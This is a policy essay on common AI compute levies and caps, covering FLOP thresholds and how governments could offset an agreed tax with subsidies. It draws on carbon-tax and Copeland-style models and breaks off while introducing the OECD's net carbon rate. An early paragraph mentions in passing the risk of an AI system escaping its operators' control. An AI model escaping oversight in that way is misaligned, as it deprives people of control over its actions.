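# Fiscal Offsetting and the Verification of AI Levies and Compute Caps

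## Levies and caps on AI compute

Compute is the computing work used to train and run AI systems. Advanced systems need a great deal of it, and it comes from specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Researchers and politicians have therefore proposed governing AI by taxing compute or limiting how much of it anyone may use. Several states could do either together. A common AI levy is a tax that each state charges at the same rate and collects at home. A compute cap is an upper limit that the states agree on. Both arrangements depend on whether participating states can tell that the others are complying.

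The case for governments acting together rests on harm that crosses borders. A company in one country may train a system that escapes its operators' control, or that helps an attacker break into networks or make a pathogen, and the damage may fall on people in countries that had no part in the decision. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people other than those who cause it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with more immediate ones such as higher electricity bills around data centers, and treats taxation as one way to make companies bear these costs. The likelihood of catastrophic harm is disputed, and a government that thinks it remote has little reason to join an agreement.

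Even a government that takes the danger seriously may hesitate to act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two states, and that each one that exercises restraint loses 3 units of growth but spares both states 2 units of expected harm. If only one acts, it ends up 1 unit worse off while the other gains 2. If both act, each loses 3 and gains 4, for a net gain of 1. Both would therefore prefer an agreement to no agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other complied.

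Companies can also move. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the jurisdiction with the lowest rate and to do their computing offshore. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has similarly said that local bans on data centers would push the infrastructure abroad, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

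A government can restrain the use of AI compute by raising its price with a levy or by limiting its quantity with a cap. A company buys compute for as long as the next hour of it is worth more than it costs. If an hour on one chip rents for $2 and a levy adds $1, the company drops the uses that are worth less than $3. The levy fixes the addition to the price but not the quantity, so if a discovery makes computing twice as valuable to companies, they will buy more of it and pay the levy. Under a cap, the quantity would stay the same, and the discovery would raise what companies were willing to pay for a permit to use a stated amount of compute. A levy's weakness is that it changes nothing for the company if the government hands back $1 for every hour on which it charges $1. Legal scholars and economists who write about carbon taxes call such fiscal offsetting "fiscal cushioning".

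### Units of compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Total FLOP measures an amount of work, such as training one model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Training runs achieve less than this peak. At 40 percent of it, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the electricity demand of a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents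 at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt for each.

### What a levy could fall on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts possible AI taxes by who pays and what triggers the payment, from data-center operators' electricity to employers' layoffs. The candidate bases for a levy on compute are FLOP, chips, electricity, tokens, and revenue or profit, and each measures something different.

A tax per FLOP comes closest to what a restraint agreement would target. It covers both training and inference (running a trained model), and it rises with every additional operation. But it requires someone to count the operations inside a data center.

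A chip tax is simpler to collect, because each purchase or import is a single event with an invoice or customs form attached. However, it taxes capacity rather than use. A company that has already paid the tax has no reason to leave the chip idle, so the tax discourages buying hardware but doesn't affect how heavily the company uses the hardware it owns.

Electricity has the advantage that utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen note that separating AI-related consumption from the rest is much harder, and they ask whether the power behind a search engine should count when the searches also generate training data for AI models. A fixed tax on electricity also becomes a smaller tax on each FLOP as companies replace their equipment, because newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour.

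Revenue and profit are the levy bases least directly tied to computing. A developer that has trained a large model but not yet sold access to it has no revenue from it. Profit is currently an even weaker base. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the largest users of compute but make no profits, and so pay no US federal corporate income tax.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and companies bill their customers for them. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a detailed case for taxing tokens. Their token tax is a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that bills $1 owes the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the model collects the money, so a company gains nothing by moving its servers to a low-tax jurisdiction, and countries without AI companies also receive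 revenue.

Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing tokens rather than FLOP. In their example, a provider's model needs F operations to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website, and engineering improvements then reduce that to F/2. The code displaces as much economic value as before, but a FLOP tax now raises half as much, while a token tax raises the same amount. They add that a token tax allows finer distinctions, since a government could set different rates for different families of models.

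The example works for a fixed charge per token, but less well for the percentage surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose. A provider whose computing costs have halved may well cut its prices, and 10 percent of a lower price is a smaller tax. Tokens are also an awkward unit because, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, the count for the same sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. They concede that FLOP taxes may be easier to audit and would welcome a combination of the two taxes.

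A larger difficulty here is the token tax's purpose. Irwin and colleagues want to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over paid work. They would tax only final consumption, exempt sales between businesses, and avoid discouraging investment in AI. But training involves no token sales, so a company could spend a year on the largest training run in history and owe nothing until it had a product on the market. Their comparison of tax types gives the FLOP tax a high "innovation risk" and the token tax a low one, which is a good reason to prefer the token tax if the aim is revenue. A group of states that wanted to slow dangerous development would draw the opposite conclusion, because they would need a levy that discourages it.

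### Caps on runs, chips and total use

A cap on a single training run limits the total FLOP used to train one model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification and found such a cap in four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the cap at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) would both set it at 10^27 FLOP. Three of the four add a lower threshold above which a run needs a licence or comes under monitoring.

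| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The simple arithmetic in the last column gives an idea of how far apart the proposals are. A facility of ordinary size for the industry today would reach the lowest ceiling in about three days. A company would need about 80,000 H100s to reach the highest within a year. Existing law uses thresholds of the same order for a milder purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer without forbidding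 the run.

A limit on individual runs does not limit the total. A thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as a single run of 10^27. A company could also keep training an existing model, so Scher and colleagues would ban such post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues add a limit on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre adds one of 10^20 FLOP/s. These limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips working together at peak speed.

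A cap on the stock of chips limits how much hardware a state or the world may hold. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, put the current world stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Two of the eight proposals, those of Scher and colleagues and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, include caps on chip production, which would limit additions to the stock. A cap on the stock also loosely limits how much the chips are used. A million H100-equivalents running at peak speed all year could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but their owners would decide how much of that capacity to use.

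The remaining possibility is a cap on total use, which would limit the number of operations that all the chips in a country may together perform in a given period, whatever the number of chips or the size of the runs. A government could then divide the total into permits. Such a cap is the closest counterpart to a levy per FLOP, which also applies to every operation, but Koopmanschap and Barten list no threshold of this kind.

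Any number fixed in FLOP will become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to lower the compute that dangerous capabilities require, so a threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering them. The F/2 example from Irwin and colleagues raises the same problem for a levy, because a developer that can reach a dangerous capability with half the operations pays half the tax.

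### Taxes and limits in late 2026

Virginia, which has a very large concentration of data centers, has the closest thing to a compute levy now in force. The state legislature's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour a data center consumes, from July 1, 2026 until July 1, 2028. It covers electricity that operators buy or generate themselves, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), and it exempts facilities whose main function is to provide internet access or communication services.

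At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the tax is 1.1 cents per chip per hour. The 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP described above would incur about $76,000 in tax, or half a percent of the roughly $14 million it would cost to rent the hardware at $2 an hour. A charge that small is unlikely to change anyone's plans, and the legislature does not seem to have intended it to. Once the state has collected $600 million in a year, it refunds the excess in proportion to consumption. If operators paid $650 million, they would get $50 million back, and the effective rate would drop to just over one cent per kilowatt-hour. The rate would keep falling as the industry used more electricity. The National Law Review infers from the refund and the expiry date that Virginia wanted to balance its budget, not deter data centers. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff*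 (2026) reports that the same budget preserved a sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment that costs the state an estimated $1.9 billion a year. That is more than three times what the new tax can bring in.

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May 2026 that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). In August, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee proposed taxing major AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever yields more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and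 the proceeds would pay for jobs in construction and care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

A separate group of bills would tax data centers. Mayer Brown lists a draft by Senator Ron Wyden for an excise tax on their gross revenue, with the rate not yet set, and a 10 percent version from Senator Ruben Gallego. It also lists a bill by Senator Bernie Moreno that, unlike the other two, would cancel state and local financial incentives by taxing each data center an amount equal to those it has received. Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027, which improves his draft's prospects. Mayer Brown still considers any of these proposals unlikely to pass on its own and finds it more plausible that Congress will include parts of them in larger bills. Sponsors will first have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

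Plans elsewhere are less specific. France's 3 percent tax on the turnover of large technology companies applies to some AI companies but is not specific to AI. The Finnish member of parliament Jessi Jokelainen has called for a tax on AI companies. Kansan Uutiset's *Tekoäly-yhtiöitä on voitava verottaa hyvinvointivaltion kantokyvyn turvaamiseksi, esittää Jessi Jokelainen* reports that she would prefer uniform European Union rules but argues for national measures until those exist.

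Nearly all of these taxes and bills are aimed at revenue, workers or local electricity costs, and none is a commitment from one government to another. As far as is publicly known, international limits on compute are also only proposals, which is how Koopmanschap and Barten describe the agreements they compare. States that wanted a common levy or cap would have no existing agreement to build on, and they would have to choose what to promise each other. Under a levy, a government promises that its companies will face a certain price for compute, after counting everything it takes from them and gives them. Under a cap, it promises that they will stay below a certain number of chips or operations. Which of these promises could other states check?

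## How a government can cancel a common tax

A government that agrees to tax an activity still controls most of the other things that determine its cost. It can subsidize the companies that pay the tax, lower their other taxes, or leave part of the tax uncollected. The agreed rate remains in law, but the companies carry on much as before.

In 1991, the economist Michael Hoel argued that a country could impose and enforce the carbon tax it had agreed to and still use production or consumption subsidies to prop up the industries that the tax hurt. Copeland (2023), in *Trade, Policy Substitution, and International Carbon Tax Agreements*, credits him with first pointing this out.

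The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener discussed fiscal cushioning in a 1999 article in the Yale Law Journal, *Global Environmental Regulation*. He objected to a common tax because a treaty binds governments, and each government then deals with its own companies through a tax code and a budget that outsiders find hard to read. Foreign inspectors could easily confirm that a country had enacted the tax, but they would have far more trouble confirming that nothing else in the budget had undone it. Wiener warned that compliance with greenhouse gas taxes "might be essentially unverifiable".

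He returned to the argument soon afterwards in a book chapter, *Policy Design for International Greenhouse Gas Control*. He names subsidies and changes to the domestic tax code as the main ways a government can cancel the tax, and adds that leaving the tax to national administrations makes the problem worse. Governments have a motive to cancel it, he writes, because they want to favor domestic interests over foreign rivals.

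Wiener preferred tradable emission permits to taxes, but people who wanted carbon taxes also accepted his point. Aldy, Ley and Parry (2008), in *A Tax-Based Approach to Slowing Global Climate Change*, argue that a carbon tax has several advantages over permits, but they still call fiscal cushioning the main drawback of using one internationally. They note that some offsets are easy to see, such as a cut in the gasoline tax, while others are made through complicated rules on how quickly companies may write off their investments.

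### The effective price

What matters to a company deciding whether to use more compute is the effective price, meaning what one more unit costs after all taxes, subsidies and unpaid liabilities:

effective price = production cost + levy − marginal subsidy − expected unpaid levy

The marginal subsidy is any aid that grows with each unit used, including a cut in another tax the company would otherwise pay on that unit. The expected unpaid levy is the part of the levy on one more unit that the company expects never to pay, after allowing for the risk of a penalty. A treaty that fixes only the levy leaves the other three terms unfixed.

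A made-up example shows how large an effect the other terms can have. Suppose a country has one AI company, which values the next unit of compute at 100 − q dollars, where q is the number of units it already uses, so each unit is worth $1 less to it than the one before. A unit costs $20 to produce and does $40 of expected harm, $10 at home and $30 abroad.

Without a levy, the company stops at 80 units, where the next unit is worth only $20. The treaty then sets a levy of $40 a unit, equal to the whole harm each unit does. The company now pays $60 a unit and stops at 40 units. This is the best outcome for the world, because every further unit would be worth less than its production cost plus the harm it does.

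If the government that collects the levy cares about its company's profits, its own revenue and the harm at home, it prefers more use than the levy alone would produce. Its best outcome is 70 units, where the next unit is worth $30, just enough to cover production and the domestic harm. It can get there by paying the company $30 for each unit, which lowers the effective price from $60 to $30. The government then collects $2,800 from the levy, pays back $2,100 and keeps $700. A levy of $10 with no subsidy would have produced the same use and revenue.

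| Policy | Effective price | Units used | Government keeps | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $20 | 80 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Levy of $40 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Levy of $40, subsidy of $30 a unit | $30 | 70 | $700 | $2,100 |
| Levy of $40, of which $30 a unit goes uncollected | $30 | 70 | $700 | $2,100 |
| Levy of $40, fixed refund of $1,600 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,200 |

Lax collection has the same effect as the subsidy, but it can be detected by comparing tax receipts with the tax base. The Tax Foundation, a US research organization, rates carbon taxes by dividing the revenue they raise by the revenue they would raise if every ton of emissions paid the full rate. In the example, the state that collects $10 of every $40 has a ratio of 0.25, so anyone who knows the quantity of compute can detect the shortfall. The state that pays a subsidy has a ratio of 1, because it collects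 the full $40 on each of 70 units. The comparison can't reveal the subsidy, because the state returns the money through a separate payment.

Copeland derives the general rule behind the example from a model of two countries that trade with each other and suffer from each other's pollution. Setting aside effects on trade, a small subsidy changes the home country's welfare by

(τ − γ) × dz/ds

where τ is the agreed tax, γ is the harm that one unit of pollution does at home, and dz/ds is the extra pollution that a slightly larger subsidy causes. The expression is positive whenever the agreed tax is higher than the harm at home. But a tax that was no higher than the harm at home would not need a treaty, since each government would choose it anyway. Any common tax that asks a government for more than it would do alone therefore also gives it a reason to offset.

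The first part of the subsidy is also the most tempting, because it brings the largest gain. In the worked example, the first $10 of subsidy is worth $250 to the country, the next $10 is worth $150, and the last $10 is worth $50. A government could get more than half of the total gain of $450 with a third of the subsidy. This makes inspection harder, because inspectors are more likely to miss a small offset than a large one.

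The size of the subsidy depends on how much harm the government expects at home. In the simplest version of Copeland's model, where pollution rises in step with output, the best subsidy equals the agreed tax minus the domestic harm, which is $30 in the example. A government that expected no harm would pay back the full $40, and use would return to 80 units. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, so under the same treaty some would be much more tempted to offset the tax than others.

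Could negotiators allow for the offset by agreeing on a higher rate? Copeland finds that they should, as long as the available subsidies are an imperfect match for the tax. A carbon tax on steelmakers and a subsidy for each ton of steel do not cancel completely, because a steelmaker that emits less per ton keeps the full subsidy and pays less tax. Let k stand for how closely the subsidy can undo the tax, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Copeland's formula then comes to

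agreed tax = harm at home + harm abroad ÷ (1 − k)

With the harms in the example, the right levy is $40 if k is 0, $70 if k is 0.5, and $310 if k is 0.9. It rises without limit as k approaches 1. In the worked example k is 1, because a subsidy on each unit of compute can exactly offset a levy on each unit, so no rate is high enough. If the treaty raised the levy to $70, the government would raise its subsidy to $60, and the company would still pay $30 a unit. The formula also implies different rates for different countries, since some can offset a levy more easily than others, which removes much of the simplicity that makes a common rate attractive.

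### Subsidies per unit and fixed refunds

A refund's effect on compute use depends on how the government pays it. Suppose the government refunds the company $1,600, the whole levy on 40 units, and pays that amount whatever the company does. One more unit of compute still costs the company $60, so it stays at 40 units. A lump-sum transfer like this can return every dollar of the levy without weakening its effect on use, whereas a marginal subsidy that returns three quarters of the money removes three quarters of the effect.

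Wiener makes the same distinction about payments to countries, which a treaty might need to persuade poorer states to join. Such payments weaken the tax if they rise with economic activity, he writes, but not if they are decoupled from emissions. He doubts that negotiators could keep them decoupled, because a country will ask for compensation in proportion to what the tax costs it, which depends on how much it emits. His doubt seems too pessimistic if the parties fix the sum once, based on past emissions, but more realistic if they revise it every few years, as a fast-growing country would surely demand.

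Revision is also a problem for refunds to companies. Suppose the government returns $30 for every unit a company used last year. This year's check is already fixed, so an inspector who looked only at that payment would see a lump sum. But the company knows that each unit it uses today will bring in $30 next year, so at an interest rate of 5 percent the refund works like a marginal subsidy of about $28.60 per unit.

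An exemption for a fixed number of units can preserve the levy's effect or cancel it, depending only on the exemption's size relative to what the company would have used. If the government exempts the first 40 units, the company saves $1,600 but still pays the full levy on any unit beyond the fortieth, so it stops at 40. If the government exempts the first 70, the company uses all 70 and pays no levy.

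Even a true lump sum can raise use by keeping a company in business. At 40 units, the company in the example earns $800 before fixed costs. If its buildings and staff cost $1,000 a year, it would close under the levy and use no compute. A $1,600 refund, paid only while it stays open, would keep it running at 40 units. Wiener raises a version of this concern about subsidies for cutting emissions, which can draw new companies into a polluting industry and raise total emissions. The calculation also assumes that the company can borrow whatever it needs for profitable projects. A company short of cash might spend a refund on more compute, whatever the price of the next unit.

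### Why a government would sign and then offset

A government might negotiate a tax and then offset it because offsetting lets it break the agreement while the others comply. That was each state's best choice in the earlier two-state example.

Each unit does $40 of harm, $10 of it at home, as it would in a world of four identical countries that share the harm equally. The table shows one country's yearly gain, which is its company's profits plus its own revenue, minus all the harm it suffers, including harm from the other three. With no taxes anywhere, the gain would be zero.

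| | Other three comply | Other three offset |
|---|---|---|
| This country complies | $800 | −$100 |
| This country offsets | $1,250 | $350 |

Each government gains $450 more by offsetting than by complying, whatever the others do. If all four offset, each ends up with $350, the same as if they had never negotiated and each had taxed its company for the domestic harm alone. A government that expects the others to comply has a strong reason to sign, because they may sign only if it does. A government that expects everyone to offset loses nothing by signing and can take credit for it.

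A country that refused to levy the tax would gain just as much, but it would be in open breach. The offsetting country can point to a law that sets the right rate and to receipts that match.

A government can also end up offsetting a tax without having planned to from the beginning. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* quotes a 2001 warning from the political scientist David Victor, who expected new carbon taxes to be added to existing distortions and to attract "political patches" until countries no longer bore the full cost of their emissions. Each patch might have a respectable purpose, such as protecting jobs in one region or helping a struggling manufacturer. In Copeland's model, governments offset even though they face no such pressures and pursue only their citizens' welfare. Lobbying would presumably make them offset more.

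### What holds a government back

Paying a subsidy uses money that the government could have spent on something else or used to cut other taxes. Copeland's model leaves out this cost by assuming that governments can raise and return money without any loss. In practice, taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, so a further dollar of revenue might cost the economy, say, $1.25. The levy on compute raises money without that damage, but each dollar of it that the government gives away has to be replaced with revenue from more damaging taxes.

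With that figure for the cost of public funds, the best subsidy in the example falls by a third, from $30 to $20. Use settles at 60 units instead of 70, and the government keeps $1,200 instead of $700. A higher cost would shrink the subsidy further, but no cost, however high, would reduce it to zero in this example.

Other claimants will want the levy's proceeds. Wiener expects payments to poorer countries to absorb much of the revenue from a global carbon tax, and Aldy and colleagues mention the pressure to spend it on special interests. A finance minister who has promised the money to hospitals cannot also return it to an AI company. Competition for the money protects better against open subsidies, which need a place in the annual budget, than against tax breaks, which reduce revenue without appearing as spending.

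Trade law also discourages some offsets. World Trade Organization rules prohibit export subsidies and allow an importing country to impose a countervailing duty, a tariff that matches the subsidy. Copeland shows that such a duty makes offsetting less attractive in export industries, although domestic production still rises somewhat even when the duty equals the subsidy. In industries that compete with imports, a trading partner can complain that a subsidy has shut out its goods, but the government can avoid the complaint by also subsidizing its own consumers, so that they buy the extra output and imports do not fall. These rules largely do not apply to goods and services that never cross a border, which seem to include a training run that a company carries out at home for its own use.

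Aldy and colleagues think the most promising way to restrain offsetting is to expose it. They propose that an independent international body regularly review each country, much as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines its members' economic policies. One set of reviews would look for offsetting through other tax laws, subsidies and regulation. Another would assess each country's progress in cutting emissions. They accept that reviews alone may not deter offsetting, but think that condemnation by other countries could establish a norm against it.

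They suggest that reviewers measure a broader effective carbon tax, which counts a country's existing energy taxes and subsidies along with the formal tax. They calculate that the US gasoline tax of about 40 cents a gallon was equivalent to $45 per ton of carbon dioxide from cars, or about $9 per ton when spread over all US emissions. If countries had to raise this broader figure together, a government that cut its gasoline tax would have to raise its formal carbon tax to make up for it.

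Aldy and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Tax preferences for energy companies are complex and opaque, although inspecting tax agencies and company accounts would help. Regulations also favor or penalize particular energy sources without any payment, and reviewers would have to convert each of them into an equivalent tax. Reviewers would also have to decide what an existing tax is for. Aldy and colleagues cite estimates that the US gasoline tax was too low even to cover the congestion, accidents and local pollution that driving causes. On that view, gasoline was subsidized, and none of the $45 should count as a carbon tax. Reviewers would need to settle such disputes before they could say whether a government was offsetting anything, and Aldy and colleagues expect the work to be controversial.

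If reviewers exposed an offset, the other countries would still need to respond. Suppose the three others in the example would start offsetting as soon as they caught the fourth. The fourth country would gain $450 a year until discovery and lose $450 a year afterwards. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, an annual chance of discovery of just over 5 percent would be enough to deter it from offsetting. Even fairly poor inspection would therefore be enough, provided the country believed that the others would carry out their threat.

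The threat to retaliate may well not be credible. While one country offsets and three comply, each of the three is still $500 better off than in a world without taxes. If they carry out their threat, that gain drops to $350. Copeland identifies this as a basic difference from trade agreements, where a country that has lost access to a market can retaliate by closing its own. Polluting more in response to pollution hurts everyone, and because the harm from a violation is spread across the world, each country would rather leave the punishment to another. Copeland mentions trade restrictions as a possible substitute.

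Another way to prevent offsetting is for each government to commit to the agreed taxes and also to the level of emissions and trade that those taxes would produce without any subsidies. Copeland proves that a government then no longer gains from offsetting. But he concedes that this commitment is essentially an emissions target, which a common tax was meant to make unnecessary.

### Revenue as a reason to collect

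Economists who favor a common carbon price, among them Martin Weitzman, William Nordhaus and Peter Cramton, do not think offsetting is fatal to the idea. Nordhaus, responding to Victor in 2005, called such concerns serious but thought that they "can be overcome". One of their main arguments is that a tax raises revenue, so finance ministries have more reason to support it than a quota that forces factories to close. Aldy and colleagues, citing the economist Richard Cooper, suggest that finance ministries in some developing countries may even campaign for carbon taxes because they badly need the money. These ministries also tend to be more powerful than environment ministries and already know how to tax fuel.

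The example supports part of this. If the government cared only about revenue, it would collect the full $40 on each of 40 units, pay no subsidy and keep $1,600. Offsetting costs it $900 of that, and a government in serious need of money would hesitate to give up more than half of its receipts.

A government's desire for revenue mainly guards against lax collection. A government that wants to help its company and can choose how to do so has little reason to under-collect the tax, which encourages evasion and leaves a visible shortfall in the accounts. It would do better to collect the full amount and return part of it to the company. The desire for revenue therefore makes the nominal levy more reliable, but not the effective price, which determines how much compute the company uses.

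The $900 is revenue the government would have had if it had complied in full, so forgoing it doesn't cut any ministry's existing budget. If the government taxed the company at $10 a unit before the treaty to cover the domestic harm, it collected $700 then and still collects $700 after signing and offsetting. If it had no tax before, it is $700 richer. The company, by contrast, would notice full compliance, because its profit would fall from $2,450 under the old $10 tax to $800.

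Revenue prevents offsetting only if someone relies on the full $1,600 and is strong enough to defend it. A government could arrange this by earmarking the proceeds for pensions or for an equal payment to every citizen before the company asked for them, and the treaty could encourage it to do so. But supporters of a common price usually count it as an advantage that each country can use the revenue as it likes. Aldy and colleagues quote Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, who would let each country decide how to use the money, including by reducing other taxes. Cutting taxes on wages leaves the effective price of carbon unchanged, but cutting taxes on electricity for heavy industry offsets the levy, even though the country's partners have allowed it.

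A government can offset a levy at little cost because the levy and the subsidy pass through the same treasury. Hoel considered an alternative that separates them, in which an international agency charges each country for its total emissions and returns the money according to a fixed formula, instead of each country taxing its own emitters. Thalmann, in a chapter on global environmental taxes, lists this as one of the two designs that scholars have discussed extensively.

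In the example, the agency would charge $30 a unit, equal to the harm abroad. Each additional unit would cost the country $20 in production, $10 in domestic harm and $30 in payments that it would not get back by using more. The government would want to stop at 40 units, the best level for the world. The $30 charge alone would leave the company at 50 units, so the government would add a $10 tax of its own in place of the subsidy it had paid before.

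Governments could circumvent even a globally administered tax by subsidizing the companies that paid it, as Wiener argued, but they would have to fund the subsidy themselves, without levy receipts, and a government that looked after the country as a whole would lose by doing so. The larger obstacle to such a tax is political. Copeland doubts that states would accept an international bureaucracy with the power to tax them, and global administration also gives up the national control of revenue that made a common tax appealing to finance ministries.

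## What happened to carbon taxes and the global minimum corporate tax

Carbon taxes have existed since 1990, long enough to show whether governments offset them. Wiener worried that governments would cancel a tax covertly, through measures that outsiders cannot easily connect to it. Governments have certainly weakened their carbon taxes, but not always covertly. Some wrote exemptions into the tax law, where any foreign government could read them. Others announced compensation for the companies that stood to lose most, often as part of the deal that got the policy passed. Evidence of covert cancellation is thin, partly because governments rarely publish the figures that would reveal it.

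### Exemptions written into the law

The carbon tax that Norway introduced in 1991 covered about two-thirds of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Haites, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Experience with Carbon Taxes and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Systems*, estimate that Norway taxed 58 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions in 2016, and they list rates of $4 to $56 per ton for 2017.

Sweden also introduced its carbon tax in 1991, at about $26 per ton. Muresianu, in *Carbon Taxes in Theory and Practice*, points out that Sweden cut an existing tax on energy use at the same time, so the total tax on electricity changed by less than the new carbon rate. In 1993 Sweden raised the general carbon rate but charged manufacturers only a quarter of it and exempted them from the energy tax.

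Aldy and colleagues conclude that the early taxes in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden varied too much between fuels and sectors to cut emissions at the lowest cost. In 1996, Dutch energy taxes even favored coal over natural gas, which is cleaner. They came to about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide from coal and $110 per ton from natural gas, which gave companies a reason to emit more.

An exemption lowers the effective price just as a subsidy would, but other countries can find it by reading the law, without inspectors. They can then object to it or demand something in return for accepting it.

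Most exemptions exist because of foreign competition. Haites and colleagues find that virtually every carbon tax and trading system protects industries that emit heavily and compete with producers abroad. Governments fear that these industries would otherwise move to countries with weaker rules and take their emissions with them. Economic models suggest that such moves could undo 5 to 20 percent of a policy's effect, although studies of what happened in Europe found no sign that industries had moved.

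A common levy would remove part of this motive, because foreign competitors would pay it too. The Nordic record may therefore overstate how much governments would exempt under a treaty. Each government would still be tempted to offset the levy while the others comply.

British Columbia's carbon tax shows how exemptions accumulate. The tax began in 2008 with a broad base. In 2012 the province gave greenhouse growers a one-time exemption worth 7.6 million Canadian dollars, and a year later it replaced this with a permanent 80 percent reduction. In 2014 it exempted gasoline and diesel for farm use. The amounts were small, with the first exemption covering less than 1 percent of taxed emissions, but the sequence fits Victor's warning about "political patches".

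### Compensation for electricity costs

The European Union caps emissions from power stations and large factories and requires a permit for each ton. Power companies pass the cost of their permits on to customers. EU law allows member governments to repay part of this cost to industries, such as aluminum and steel, that use a lot of electricity and compete with producers outside the EU. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines set the usual limit at 75 percent of the cost.

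The payment depends on how much a plant produces and on a standard amount of electricity per ton of product. Suppose the standard for a metal is 10 megawatt-hours per ton, generating each megawatt-hour releases half a ton of carbon dioxide, and a permit to emit one ton costs €80. The carbon cost is then €40 per megawatt-hour, or €400 per ton of metal, and the government may repay €300 of it.

A plant that needs only 9 megawatt-hours still receives €300 and saves €40 in carbon costs, so it keeps its full incentive to use less electricity. But an additional ton of metal now adds €100 in carbon costs instead of €400, so the plant has much less reason to cut production. Because the compensation subsidizes additional metal but not additional electricity, it only partly offsets the carbon price, which is the kind of imperfect match that Copeland's k describes.

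This compensation is part of the policy's published design. It does less damage than it would alongside a carbon tax, where it would raise total emissions. The EU has capped the total number of permits, so if aluminum smelters emit more, somebody else under the cap has to emit less.

### Fuel taxes and subsidies after 2022

The clearest recent case of governments working against their own carbon prices came in 2022, when fuel prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany cut its energy tax on motor fuels from June to August of that year, by about 14 cents a liter for diesel. Haites and colleagues use a conversion factor of 374 liters of diesel per ton of carbon dioxide, which makes the cut worth about €52 per ton. Germany's carbon price on diesel was then €30 per ton. The government left that price in place, but the tax cut more than offset it.

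Many other governments also intervened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, estimates that emergency energy support cost $164 billion worldwide in 2022, $89 billion in 2023 and $58 billion in 2024. The number of measures with a reported cost fell more slowly over the same period, by about a third, from 284 to 192. Total support for fossil fuels, of which these measures are a small part, was $916 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025). That was less than the year before but still above historical averages, and 84 percent of it went to consumption.

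Governments announced these measures openly and adopted them to help households and businesses with their bills. The UN Tax Committee's *The Interaction of Carbon Taxation with other National Measures* (2025) calls policies that work against a carbon tax "countervailing" and says that other social goals may justify them. Germany had not agreed with other countries to keep the combined tax on diesel at a certain level, so its cut broke no promise. Under a treaty for a common carbon tax of €30, it could have made the same cut and given the same explanation.

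### How the OECD calculates a net carbon price

The OECD publishes a net effective carbon rate, which is close to the broader effective carbon tax that Aldy and colleagues wanted reviewers to measure. *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (OECD, 2025) explains most of the method.

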